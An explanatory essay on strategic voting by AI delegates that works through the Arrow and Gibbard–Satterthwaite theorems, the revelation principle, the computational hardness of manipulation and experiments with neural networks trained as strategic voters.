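# Strategic voting among AI delegates: what the impossibility theorems rule out and which voting rules still give guarantees

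## AI delegates, ballots and voting rules

Strategic voting means casting a ballot that misstates the voter's preferences in the hope of getting a better result than an honest ballot would bring. For example, a supporter of a small party might vote for whichever of the two large parties they dislike less. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn many opinions into one decision, have studied strategic voting mostly with human voters in mind. More recently, researchers have designed, and in a few cases run, collective decisions in which AI systems cast the votes. These systems can quickly compute when misstating their preferences would benefit them.

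An AI delegate is an AI system that votes in a collective decision on behalf of a person, a group or a moral theory, or to pursue an objective of its own. Its principal is the person, group or theory whose preferences it should represent.

### Whom a delegate votes for

Most of the existing work concerns delegates that represent a person. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, proposed "voting avatars", mainly as a remedy for low turnout. For example, when Madrid let its citizens vote online on plans for one of its main squares, 8% of those eligible took part. In the paper's central short story, an avatar reads the day's political agenda, follows the debates and votes for a citizen named Sylvia. It has learned her views from the votes she still casts herself every month, her emails and social media, and the conversations they have whenever it gets a decision wrong.

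Language models have made it possible to build parts of this. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to stand in for individual people in groups of three to five that were looking for a consensus statement on a political question. They propose judging a stand-in by whether the decision procedure gives results worth the same, on average, to everyone taking part as it would with the real person. Testing whether the stand-in copies the person's every phrase would be too strict, because much of the phrasing doesn't affect the result, but also too lax, because small errors can compound over several rounds of discussion.

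Political theorists use "delegate" more narrowly, for a representative who votes as the constituents would, and contrast it with a trustee, who votes for what he judges good for them. An AI delegate in the wide sense can be either, and the choice can change its votes considerably. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025) had models vote on behalf of a hundred invented Americans. When GPT-4o predicted how each would vote, 66% supported more immigration. When it weighed their long-term interests instead, 98% did, which was much closer to the model's own default answer.

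A delegate can also represent a moral theory. Someone who must act without knowing whether utilitarianism or Kantian ethics is correct might give each theory a delegate and let the delegates vote. Philosophers call this a moral parliament. Unlike a person, a theory cannot correct its delegate, so somebody has to work out from its texts how it ranks the options, and people who accept the theory may disagree about the ranking.

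Finally, some AI systems vote for objectives of their own. Grandi names coordinating societies of artificial agents as one of the two main uses researchers have in mind for computational work on voting. For example, delivery robots from several firms might have to settle on a single traffic plan, with each robot scoring the plans by how fast its own parcels would arrive. Such a delegate has no principal whose wishes it could misread, and its objective determines its preferences.

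### Ballots, profiles and rules

A ballot is whatever a voter submits, such as one name, a ranking or a set of scores. A sincere ballot reports the voter's true preferences, which for a delegate with a principal are the principal's preferences. A profile is the list of all voters' preferences, or of all their ballots, in one decision. A voting rule is a function that assigns an outcome to every possible profile of ballots.

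Three voting rules come up often. Under plurality, each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all *n* options. The top place earns *n* − 1 points, the next *n* − 2, and so on down to 0 (so 2, 1 and 0 with three options), and the option with the highest total wins. Instant runoff, also known as ranked-choice voting or the Hare rule, also uses ranked ballots. An option wins if more than half of the ballots rank it first. Otherwise, the count drops the option with the fewest first places, transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining option on that ballot, and repeats until one option has a majority.

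These rules can disagree even when everybody votes sincerely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with 21 voters and four options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Plurality elects A with 8 votes, although 13 of the 21 voters put A last. Borda elects B with 44 points, against 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D. Instant runoff drops D and then C, whose six ballots pass to B, and B beats A by 13 to 8. Yet C would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, by 13 to 8 against A, 11 to 10 against B and 14 to 7 against D. An option that does this is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that such an option ought to win. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda preferred to count the size of the victories as well, and theorists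 still disagree about who was right.

Condorcet's criterion has a gap, though, which three delegates are enough to expose:

| Delegate | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Suppose delegate 1 ranks three options A, B, C, delegate 2 ranks them B, C, A, and delegate 3 ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Plurality and Borda also produce three-way ties, since each option gets one first-place vote and three Borda points. If ties go to the option earliest in the alphabet, A wins under plurality, which is the worst result for delegate 2. But if delegate 2 votes for C instead of B, C wins by two votes to one, and delegate 2 gets its second choice.

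### One manipulation in full

Delegate 2's vote there is an example of manipulation, the technical term for casting an insincere ballot to get an outcome the voter prefers. Conitzer and Walsh note in their chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that one may well deny that such a vote is manipulative in the everyday sense.

A tie is not needed to start with. Take five delegates and the Borda count, again with ties going to the earlier letter. Three delegates rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. If all are sincere, A collects 2 points from each of the three, which makes 6. B collects 1 from each of the three and 2 from each of the two, which makes 7. C has 2. So B wins. Now one of the three hands in A, C, B instead:

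| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sincere | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One delegate reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A (tie-break) |

The delegate had already ranked A first, so it could help A further only by taking a point away from B. It did this by falsely ranking C above B, but C was too far behind to win even with the extra point.

Software finds such a ballot easily. Conitzer and Walsh describe a procedure that Bartholdi and colleagues published in 1989. It works for plurality, Borda and many other rules when the manipulator knows the other ballots. The manipulator ranks the option it wants to win first, then fills each lower place with any remaining option that can go there without overtaking the first. Here A goes first. In second place, B would reach 7 and C only 3, so C goes second and B last.

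The false ballot can also leave the delegate worse off than a sincere one. Suppose that the other two A-supporters also report A, C, B, and that the two B-supporters anticipate this and report C, B, A. If our delegate reports A, C, B, the totals are A 6, B 2 and C 7, and C, its worst option, wins. If it sincerely reports A, B, C, A and C tie at 6 and A wins. Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative whatever the other players do. This delegate has no dominant strategy, because A, C, B fails against the second set of opponents and every other ballot fails against the first. Its best choice depends on how it expects the others to vote, which gives it a reason to predict their ballots.

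A rule is strategyproof if no single voter can ever gain by manipulation, whatever the others do, which makes the sincere ballot a dominant strategy for everyone. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof because voters can never help the option they prefer by voting for the other one. With three or more options, strategyproof rules are very rare. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that every significant voting system that leaves nothing to chance can then be manipulated.

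### Why a loyal delegate misreports

In the Borda example, a delegate can cast a false ballot because it serves its principal faithfully, so the ballot is not a sign of misalignment, the condition of an AI system that pursues ends its users or developers do not share. If the delegate represents a woman who wants A, she gets B when it votes sincerely and A when it misreports. The more faithfully it serves her, the stronger its reason to misreport. A delegate with an objective of its own would face the same calculation. The incentive comes from the rule together with the other ballots, so training the delegate to care more about its principal would not remove it.

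In Grandi's story, Sylvia's avatar has a setting for strategic voting, which she has left unchecked, "like most of her friends claim to do". The owner chooses whether to vote strategically, and an avatar that follows the setting is obedient either way. The outcome test of Jarrett and colleagues has a similar consequence, although they do not discuss it. If the person would have voted strategically, a stand-in that votes sincerely can change the result, and it then counts as a worse representative.

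Strategy may begin before the delegate votes, when its principal decides how much to reveal to it. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) analyses a model with two people, each of whom has a preferred point on a line and an AI representative. The representative starts from a guess about the population at large and moves towards its own person's point as that person reveals more. Revealing takes effort, and the decision is the average of the two representatives' reports. Nobody lies in this model, but two people on opposite sides of the initial guess compete, each revealing more because the other does, while two people on the same side are tempted to reveal less and rely on the other's effort. So even when a representative honestly reports everything it has learned, its report reflects a strategic choice by its principal. This result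 describes equilibria in a simple model, and real users may be less calculating.

So when a delegate's ranking differs from its principal's, the ballot alone does not show whether the delegate misunderstood the principal, is pursuing some other goal, or is voting strategically on the principal's behalf.

### Why designers want sincere ballots

It is not obvious why anyone should object if a loyal delegate manipulates a vote to benefit its principal. In the Borda example, the false ballot arguably improved the result, since three of the five delegates put A first and A is the Condorcet winner. Conitzer and Walsh concede a similar point about plurality, where voters who desert a hopeless third candidate may just elect whoever would have won a runoff. They cite Dowding and van Hees, who argued in 2008 that democrats should not worry about manipulation at all.

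Nothing guarantees such a good result. In the profile where all three A-supporters misreport and the two B-supporters respond, C wins even though all five delegates prefer B to C. That profile is not stable, because any of the three A-supporters could rescue A by returning to its sincere ballot, but delegates that vote once and simultaneously have no chance to do so. Conitzer and Walsh also describe a stable failure, in which a widely liked option loses because everyone expects it to lose, possibly even when everyone knows it is liked. When ballots are sincere, the outcome at least depends on what the voters want rather than on what they expect of each other.

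Conitzer and Walsh point out that after an election full of strategic ballots, nobody learns how popular the losing options really were, which makes it harder to find better options next time. I would be surprised if AI delegates made this easier.

The voting record matters more with AI delegates because principals use it to supervise them. Sylvia can correct her avatar only if its votes show what it takes her views to be. If she prefers B to C but finds A, C, B on its ballot, she cannot tell whether the avatar has her preferences wrong or is voting strategically on her behalf.

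Manipulation also favours whoever is better at it. Conitzer and Walsh observe that less informed human voters cast less effective votes. With AI delegates, people who have a strong model and plenty of computing power would have an advantage over people with a cheap model, even though each person has one vote. Under a strategyproof rule, a delegate gains nothing by predicting how others will vote, so being bad at prediction doesn't put it at a disadvantage. A cheaper model may still understand its principal less well, which no voting rule can fix. Where manipulation is advantageous, even equally capable delegates put effort into outguessing one another that they could have put into something useful.

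### Whether the losers have reason to accept the result

A separate objection applies to AI delegates that represent people, even if every ballot is sincere and accurate. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) start from the premise that an election gives the losers a reason to accept defeat, because they took part in a transparent procedure and were outvoted. They grant that AI representatives might one day track people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they find it hard to see why people should accept a decision that AI representatives make against them. They add that nobody develops civic virtue by handing politics to a machine, and that representatives trained on a person's existing views deprive that person of the chance to change those views by arguing with opponents. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic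 Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly argues that AI should help citizens express themselves and understand one another without speaking for them.

Lazar and Manuali's complaint is about who produces an outcome, so better prediction does not answer it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a modelling study of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Artificial delegates for absent voters brought results into line with those under full turnout and spread influence more evenly. This is good evidence, within the model, that delegates can reproduce an outcome. *Habermolt* (2026), which reports on a deployed platform where AI agents deliberate for people, acknowledges that representation of any kind leaves a "legitimacy gap".

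Much of Lazar and Manuali's objection is that nobody can inspect the function a language model uses to merge many opinions into one verdict. When AI delegates vote by Borda or plurality, anyone can recount the ballots. The objection seems strongest at the earlier step, where a delegate turns a citizen's views into a ballot. A losing citizen cannot check that step so easily, and strategic voting by the delegate makes it even harder to check.

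## What the theorems of Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite rule out

Plurality and the Borda count both rewarded a false ballot in the examples above. In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote that a rule that never does so seemed unlikely to exist, but they could prove this only for one class of majority procedures. Gibbard gave the first general proof in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite found another independently in 1975.

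Gibbard's proof relied on a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow's theorem is about whether a group can turn its members' rankings into a single group ranking, not about strategy. Both theorems are short enough to check by hand with three options.

### Arrow's theorem

Take a procedure that receives a ranking from every voter and returns a ranking for the group, in which options may tie. Arrow's four conditions, roughly as Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, formulates them, are these:

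- All preferences allowed: voters may have any rankings whatever, and the procedure still returns a ranking for the group.
- Unanimity: if every voter ranks A above B, the group ranks A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B, and not on where anybody places C.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.

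With three or more options, no procedure meets all four.

Majority voting on each pair of options meets the last three, but it returns no ranking when the majorities form a cycle. Borda always returns a ranking but fails independence. In the five-delegate example, the manipulator exploited this failure by casting a false ballot that brought A level with B, although no delegate had changed its order of A and B.

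Geanakoplos proves the theorem by looking for a pivotal voter, one whose ballot alone moves an option from the bottom of the group's ranking to the top. He then shows that any procedure that meets the first three conditions has a dictator.

The proof first shows that if every delegate ranks B either first or last, the group must also rank B strictly first or strictly last, even if the delegates are evenly split. Suppose instead that the group ranks some option A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as another option C. Now let every delegate who ranks A above C swap the two, leaving B where it is. Because B is at one end of every ballot, the swap doesn't change any delegate's order of A and B or of B and C. By independence, the group still ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, and therefore A at least as high as C. But every delegate now ranks C above A, so by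 unanimity the group must as well, which is a contradiction.

Next, let three delegates all rank B last. By unanimity the group ranks B last. One after another, the delegates move B from last place to first, and when all three have done so, the group must rank B first. At every stage B is first or last on each ballot, so by the preliminary fact the group never has B in the middle. B jumps from bottom to top when one particular delegate moves it. Suppose this is delegate 2. (With more delegates, those who moved earlier behave like delegate 1 below, and those still to move behave like delegate 3.)

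| | Before the jump | After the jump | Test profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate 1 | B first | B first | B first |
| Delegate 2 | B last | B first | A, B, C |
| Delegate 3 | B last | B last | B last |
| Group | B last | B first | A, B, C |

In the test profile, delegates 1 and 3 may order A and C either way. Each delegate orders A and B as it did before the jump, when the group ranked B last, so the group ranks A above B. Each delegate orders B and C as it did after the jump, when the group ranked B first, so the group ranks B above C. The group therefore ranks A above C. Since delegates 1 and 3 could order A and C either way, this holds whenever delegate 2 ranks A above C. Swapping A and C in the argument shows that the group also ranks C above A whenever delegate 2 does.

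That leaves the pairs that include B. Repeating the argument with C in B's role shows that some delegate decides between A and B. It has to be delegate 2, because the group's order of A and B reversed at the jump, when only delegate 2 changed a ballot. The same reasoning with A in B's role shows that delegate 2 also decides between B and C, so delegate 2 is a dictator.

In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow (2009) wrote out two of Geanakoplos's proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, derived the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from them, and discussed gaps he had found in the field's published proofs.

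### From a strategyproof rule to a dictator

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about voting rules, which return a winner rather than a ranking. It applies to deterministic rules that choose exactly one winner at every profile, when at least three options can win and voters can have any strict ranking, meaning one without ties. Any such rule that is strategyproof is dictatorial.

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a proof that uses a property called monotonicity. Under a monotonic rule, a winning option A still wins after some voters change their ballots, as long as none of them moves A below an option they had ranked it above.

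Every strategyproof rule is monotonic. Suppose A wins when one voter submits ballot L, but B wins when that voter replaces L with M, where A is still above everything it was above on L. A voter whose true ranking is L must prefer A to B, since otherwise it would gain by submitting M. So A is above B on L, and therefore on M too. But then a voter whose true ranking is M would get B by voting sincerely and could get A, which it prefers, by submitting L. A strategyproof rule rules this out, so the winner does not change. When several voters change their ballots, the same reasoning applies to each of them in turn.

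Because each of the three options wins at some profile, monotonicity implies unanimity, meaning that an option all voters rank first always wins. If A wins at one profile, it still wins after every voter moves it to the top and reorders the other options in any way, since no option has risen above A on any ballot. This covers every profile where all voters rank A first, and the same argument applies to B and C.

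It also follows that if A wins and a voter swaps A with B, the option ranked directly below it, the new winner is either A or B. If a third option C won after the swap, it would also have won before the swap, because undoing the swap does not lower C.

Now let three delegates all report A, C, B, so that A wins. One after another, each delegate raises B to the top of its ballot, one place at a time. At the end B wins, so at some point a single delegate's swap of A and B changed the winner from A to B. Suppose again that delegate 2 made that swap. The first two rows of the table show the ballots just before and after it.

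| Profile | Delegate 1 | Delegate 2 | Delegate 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | A |
| P2 | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | B |
| P3 | B, C, A | B, A, C | C, A, B | B |
| P4 | B, C, A | A, B, C | C, A, B | A |
| P5 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, A, B | A |
| P6 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, B, A | A |

Between P2 and P3, delegates 1 and 3 swap A and C. B does not fall, so it still wins. In P4, delegate 2 puts A back above B, and the winner must be A or B. If B won, undoing the swaps of delegates 1 and 3 would leave B the winner of P1, but A won P1. So A wins P4.

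P5 is the same as P4 except that delegates 1 and 2 have swapped B and C. This does not lower A, so A still wins. In P6, delegate 3 swaps A and B, so again the winner is A or B. All three delegates now rank C above B. If B won, delegate 2 could raise C to first place without lowering B, and B would still win although all three ballots had C first, which violates unanimity. So A wins P6, even though delegates 1 and 3 both rank it last.

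In P6, A is already at the bottom of every ballot except delegate 2's. Changing the ballots to any profile in which delegate 2 ranks A first therefore puts no new option above A on any ballot, so A wins whenever delegate 2 ranks it first. The same argument with the letters changed shows that B and C each have a delegate who can always make that option win by ranking it first. These must all be the same delegate, because two different delegates could rank different options first, and only one option can win.

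Plurality, which has no dictator, matches the table through P4 if ties go to the earlier letter. In P4, each option has one vote and A wins the tie. In P5, C has two votes and wins, which departs from the table, so plurality is not monotonic. Delegate 1 can exploit this failure in P4, which is the majority cycle from the previous section with the delegates renumbered. The same false vote for C gets delegate 1 a better result here.

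Reny prints his proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem beside a proof of Arrow's theorem. The steps are nearly identical, except that the proof of Arrow's theorem uses independence where the other uses monotonicity. In *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root*, Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò derive both theorems from a single principle.

### Debates, bargaining and richer ballots

Instead of ranking the options, delegates in a forum for AI systems could score them, argue about them, or make offers over several rounds. Ordering the options by total score gets around Arrow's theorem, because the group's order of A and B then depends only on the scores for A and B, and no delegate is a dictator.

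They do not avoid Gibbard's theorem, which applies to game forms, meaning any procedure that turns the participants' actions into an outcome. The result on voting rules is a special case. *Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009), a set of lecture slides on the 1973 paper, gives the definitions. Each player has a set of strategies, and a game form assigns one outcome to every combination of strategies. The game form is straightforward if each player has a dominant strategy whatever its preferences are. A player is a dictator if, for every possible outcome, it has a strategy that guarantees that outcome whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

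A strategy here is a complete plan. In a debate followed by a vote, it would specify the delegate's opening speech, its answer to every possible reply, and its vote after every possible course of the debate. The number of such plans would be enormous, but the forum would still be a game form as long as the delegates' plans together determine the outcome. Language models choose their words partly at random, but this does not avoid the theorem, because if a random mixture of plans were dominant for a delegate, each plan in the mixture would be dominant too.

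A game form need not have voters report their preferences, so it does not specify which strategy is honest. This matters for approval voting, where a voter approves as many options as it likes and the option with the most approvals wins. Suppose one of five delegates ranks A first, B second and C third, and ties are broken alphabetically. If the other four give A two approvals, B three and C none, the delegate should approve only A, so that A ties with B and wins. Approving B as well would elect B. But if the others give A no approvals, B two and C three, it should approve both A and B, so that B ties with C and wins. Neither ballot misstates the delegate's ranking, but the delegate has to guess how the others will vote to choose between them.

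The proof for game forms uses the theorem on voting rules. Suppose a forum gave every delegate a dominant plan for each ranking it could have. Then a clerk could take a ranking from each delegate, carry out the dominant plan for that ranking, and adopt whatever the forum would have decided. A delegate that gave a false ranking would only make the clerk carry out a plan that is no better for that delegate, so the clerk's procedure is a strategyproof voting rule.

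Every outcome possible in the forum is still possible under the clerk. If some combination of plans leads to X, the delegates can switch one at a time to their dominant plans for a ranking with X first, and the outcome stays X after each switch. So if the forum had at least three possible outcomes, the clerk's rule has a dictator, and a similar argument shows that the same delegate could dictate in the forum. Gibbard's own proof uses Arrow's theorem in its last part.

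So in a forum that doesn't use chance, no amount of debate, bargaining or detail on the ballot can give every delegate a dominant strategy, unless one delegate dictates or only two outcomes are possible. In any other such forum, some delegate with some set of preferences will have to predict what the others will do to act well. Debate can still help, because the theorem assumes fixed preferences, while a good argument may change what a delegate or its principal wants, or correct a mistake about what an option would lead to.

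### The revelation principle

Gibbard's clerk can also work where nobody has a dominant strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. If the players have private information, such as their own preferences, the equivalent is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player does as well as it can on average, given its beliefs about the others. The revelation principle is that any equilibrium outcome of any procedure can also arise from a procedure in which the players just report their private information and honest reporting is an equilibrium.

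The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey that accompanied that year's economics prize, gives a short proof of the revelation principle. Suppose that in equilibrium a player with preferences *t* sends the message *m*(*t*). A new procedure asks each player for its preferences and sends the corresponding message on its behalf. Falsely reporting *t*′ would have the same effect as sending *m*(*t*′) in the original procedure, which the player had no reason to do, so it has no reason to misreport. Gibbard's 1973 paper contained the first version of the principle, for dominant strategies, and Roger Myerson later extended it to procedures with several stages.

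Haggling over a price shows what the principle can rule out. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know their own value for an object and consider the other's equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They name prices simultaneously, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a seller who values the object at *w* generally asks 2*w*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer who values it at *v* generally bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if *v* exceeds *w* by at least 0.25. With *w* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.7, the seller asks about 0.58 and the buyer bids 0.55, so there is no sale, although both would have gained from a price of 0.6.

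In an honest version of this procedure, both parties would tell a broker their true values and the broker would shade their prices for them, which would block the same sales. Because every procedure has an honest version, Myerson and Satterthwaite could study only the honest ones and draw conclusions about all of them. They found that if both parties are free to walk away, no procedure captures every gain from trade, and none has a higher average gain than the equilibrium just described. Two AI delegates negotiating under these conditions would therefore do no better on average, however many offers they exchanged.

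A principal who tells her delegate everything and lets it vote strategically is in much the same position as someone who uses the broker. She has no reason to lie to the delegate, but the group gets the result of a strategic vote.

The broker also has to know which equilibrium to play, and a procedure can have many. Suppose three delegates vote by plurality, and all of them rank C last but vote for C. This is a Nash equilibrium, since C still wins two votes to one if any one delegate switches. Honest reporting may likewise be one of several equilibria, some of them bad.

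### Rules that return ties

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes a single winner, but most actual rules sometimes produce ties. A delegate's best ballot may then depend on how it expects ties to be broken. Earlier extensions of the theorem assumed that all voters assign the same probabilities to the ways a tie could be broken. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, proved a version with almost no restriction on ties or on beliefs about them. In its usual textbook form, it covers rules under which at least three options can each win outright. Under any such rule, either there is a voter whose first choice is always among the winners, or a false ballot sometimes helps a voter who expects every tie to break in its favor or one who expects every tie to break against it.

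Some rules pass this test, but they leave a great deal undecided. One of them declares every option that at least one delegate ranks first a winner. If only one option can take effect, ties must be broken, and if a fixed order breaks them, the theorem for single winners applies again. Suppose ties go to the earlier letter and two of three delegates rank B first. The third, whose true ranking is C, A, B, can then put A first and get A instead of B.

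### What each assumption leaves open

Any strategyproof rule other than dictatorship must drop one of the theorem's assumptions. The simplest to drop is the assumption that at least three options can win, because majority voting between two options is strategyproof. Splitting a choice among three options into two-way votes doesn't remove that assumption, because all three can still win. In the previous section's majority cycle, delegate 1 ranks A first, B second and C last. If A meets B and the winner meets C, sincere voting elects A in the first round and C in the second, which is delegate 1's worst outcome. If delegate 1 instead votes for B in the first round, B wins both rounds.

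The theorem also assumes that voters may have any ranking, but some decisions involve less variety. If the options lie on a line, as speed limits do, and every voter has a best point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side, then choosing the median of the voters' best points is strategyproof. A designer cannot create such preferences by refusing ballots that don't fit this pattern. A delegate that prefers both extremes to the middle would still do so, but would have no sincere ballot to cast. Designers who write the delegates' objectives have more control over preferences than the organisers of a human election do.

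Letting chance affect the outcome helps, within limits. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) shows that every straightforward procedure that assigns a probability to each option is a random mixture of two types. In one type a single player controls the outcome, and in the other only two outcomes are possible. Gibbard had proved a similar result for ranked ballots in 1977. For example, the organisers might toss a coin. On heads a randomly drawn delegate chooses the outcome, and on tails the delegates hold a majority vote between two randomly drawn options. Every delegate then does best by voting sincerely, but the group will sometimes end up with an option that most delegates dislike.

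Payments work because delegates then rank outcomes that combine an option with a charge for each delegate. Every delegate prefers to pay less itself, so some rankings of outcomes are no longer possible. If the value a delegate places on an option also doesn't depend on how much money the delegate has, charging the VCG payment makes honesty a dominant strategy.

A designer may also settle for equilibrium instead of dominant strategies, but for Nash equilibrium this often gains nothing. Suppose a designer wants a procedure in which every Nash equilibrium elects the option that a given voting rule prescribes. Eric Maskin showed that this is possible only if the rule is monotonic. As Reny notes, it follows that if there are three or more options, all rankings are allowed, and the rule picks one winner for each profile of rankings, then a rule that also respects unanimity is again dictatorial.

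The designer has more options if they accept any of several outcomes at some profiles. With at least three participants, it is then enough that the rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity and never lets one participant block an option that all the others rank first.

Bayesian equilibrium is a weaker requirement, because honesty has to be the best policy only on average. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a scheme by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet for funding public projects. The scheme is fully efficient and its payments balance, which VCG payments generally do not, but some people would opt out if they could. All such guarantees depend on what the participants believe about one another. A delegate that expects unusual behaviour from the others, perhaps because several principals have just switched to a new model, may do better by misreporting.

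### What the theorems do not show

The theorems establish only that a profitable false ballot exists in at least one profile of rankings. With three delegates and three options, A, B and C, there are 216 profiles of strict rankings. Under plurality with ties broken alphabetically, a single delegate can gain by misreporting in 36 of them. In these profiles, the three first choices all differ and at least one of the delegates supporting B and C ranks A last. The theorems would still hold if there were only one such profile, and they don't show how often the 36 would occur in practice.

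The theorems also don't address how hard it is to find a false ballot that helps the voter. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons why people who could manipulate a vote do not, and quotes a philosophy handbook's remark that such ignorance and stupidity are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". These reasons may apply less to AI delegates, although the delegates may know as little as anyone else about how others will vote, and their developers may have trained them not to misreport their preferences.

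Manipulation does not necessarily do harm. The false Borda ballot in the previous section, for example, elected the Condorcet winner. Nor does removing the incentive to manipulate guarantee a good outcome. A dictatorship never gives anyone a reason to misreport, but in profile P6 it enacts an option that two of the three delegates rank last.

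## Neural networks and language models as strategic voters

The theorems guarantee that a profitable false ballot exists at some profile, but a delegate still has to find it. If the search took too much computation, a manipulable rule could still be safe in practice. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, propose protecting elections this way and describe a voting rule under which counting the votes is quick but working out how to exploit the other ballots is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem without the computing time growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger. They also note that many standard rules lack this protection. Under plurality and Borda, a delegate can run the short procedure described earlier once for each option it prefers to the sincere winner, and it will find a profitable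 ballot if there is one.

In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that the single transferable vote, which can fill several seats and is the same as instant runoff when there is only one, is hard to manipulate in the same sense. The short procedure fails here because the order of elimination depends on the manipulator's own ballot. A delegate may do best by keeping a weak option in the race until a strong one is eliminated. Lieberman and Jones (2026), in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, compared several rules for electing committees and also found versions of the single transferable vote relatively resistant. But under every rule they studied, a voter can sometimes gain by ranking another candidate above its favourite.

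### Why hardness protects little in a small body

NP-completeness describes how much harder the worst cases get as the number of options grows. A small body usually has few options, so a delegate that knows the other ballots can count the election once for each ranking it could submit and choose the one that gives the best result. Five options have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 rankings. Ten have about 3.6 million, which an ordinary computer can still check. Twenty have more than 10¹⁸, too many to check, but few committees choose among 20 options at once.

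A worst-case result also allows a rule to be hard to manipulate at a few contrived profiles and easy to manipulate at all the others. Several mathematicians have therefore strengthened the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem so that it gives a minimum probability that manipulation succeeds. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008) considered a random profile, with every ranking equally likely, in which a randomly chosen voter replaces its ballot with a random one. Their result covers rules for three options that treat all options alike and differ from every dictatorship at a fair share of profiles. Under such a rule, the chance that the new ballot gets the voter a better outcome shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of the number of voters. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel extended the result to four or more options, and Mossel and Rácz (2013) dropped the requirement that the rule treat all options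 alike.

Under plurality with three delegates, three options and alphabetical tie-breaking, the chance that a random guess helps is 2 in 81, or about 2.5%. But a delegate that knows the other ballots can count the votes for each guess before submitting one, and keep drawing until one helps. So under the rules these theorems cover, manipulations cannot be computationally hard to find at nearly every random profile. The theorems are less informative about a particular committee, because the chance they guarantee may be tiny. They also assume uniformly random rankings, while members of a real group tend to share some opinions.

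### How well small networks learn to manipulate

A delegate often has only partial information about the other ballots, such as a poll. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how much a manipulator can gain in that situation. They trained over 100,000 neural networks, in 26 sizes, to act as the one strategic voter in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. Everyone else voted sincerely. Besides plurality, Borda and instant runoff, they tested five rules that always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one:

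| Rule | What it does when there is no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| Black's | Elects the Borda winner |
| Nanson | Repeatedly drops the options with below-average Borda scores |
| Minimax | Elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest |
| Split Cycle | Ignores the narrowest victory in each majority cycle, then elects any option that is left undefeated |
| Stable Voting | Works like Split Cycle, with further comparisons to choose among several winners |

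Each network received one of six kinds of information about the election:

- how many voters put each option first
- the order of the options by first places, without the numbers
- the winning margin in every head-to-head vote
- the order of those margins by size
- only which option wins each head-to-head vote
- only which option would win if everybody voted sincerely

The network also received the manipulator's utilities, which are numbers for how much the manipulator values each option. It assigned a probability to every possible ranking. During training, the researchers worked out the best rankings from the full profile and adjusted the network to make them more probable. In tests, the network cast the ranking it gave the highest probability.

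They measured profit as the manipulator's utility from the result minus its utility had it voted sincerely, divided by the difference in utility between its favourite and least favourite options. A ballot that changes the result from the manipulator's least favourite option to its favourite scores 1, and one that backfires scores below 0. For comparison, they computed the profit of an ideal manipulator that sees every ballot and always casts the best one in response.

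Large enough networks learned to gain by voting strategically under all eight rules, knowing only which option wins each head-to-head vote. This held for two of the three ways of generating preferences: independent random utilities, and rankings scattered around a shared one. Plurality and especially Borda were highly manipulable, and exploiting Borda took smaller networks than exploiting Stable Voting. Knowing the exact margins added little except under Borda and Black's rule, which falls back on Borda. First-place counts were much less useful, and with six options they were enough to exploit plurality but almost no other rule.

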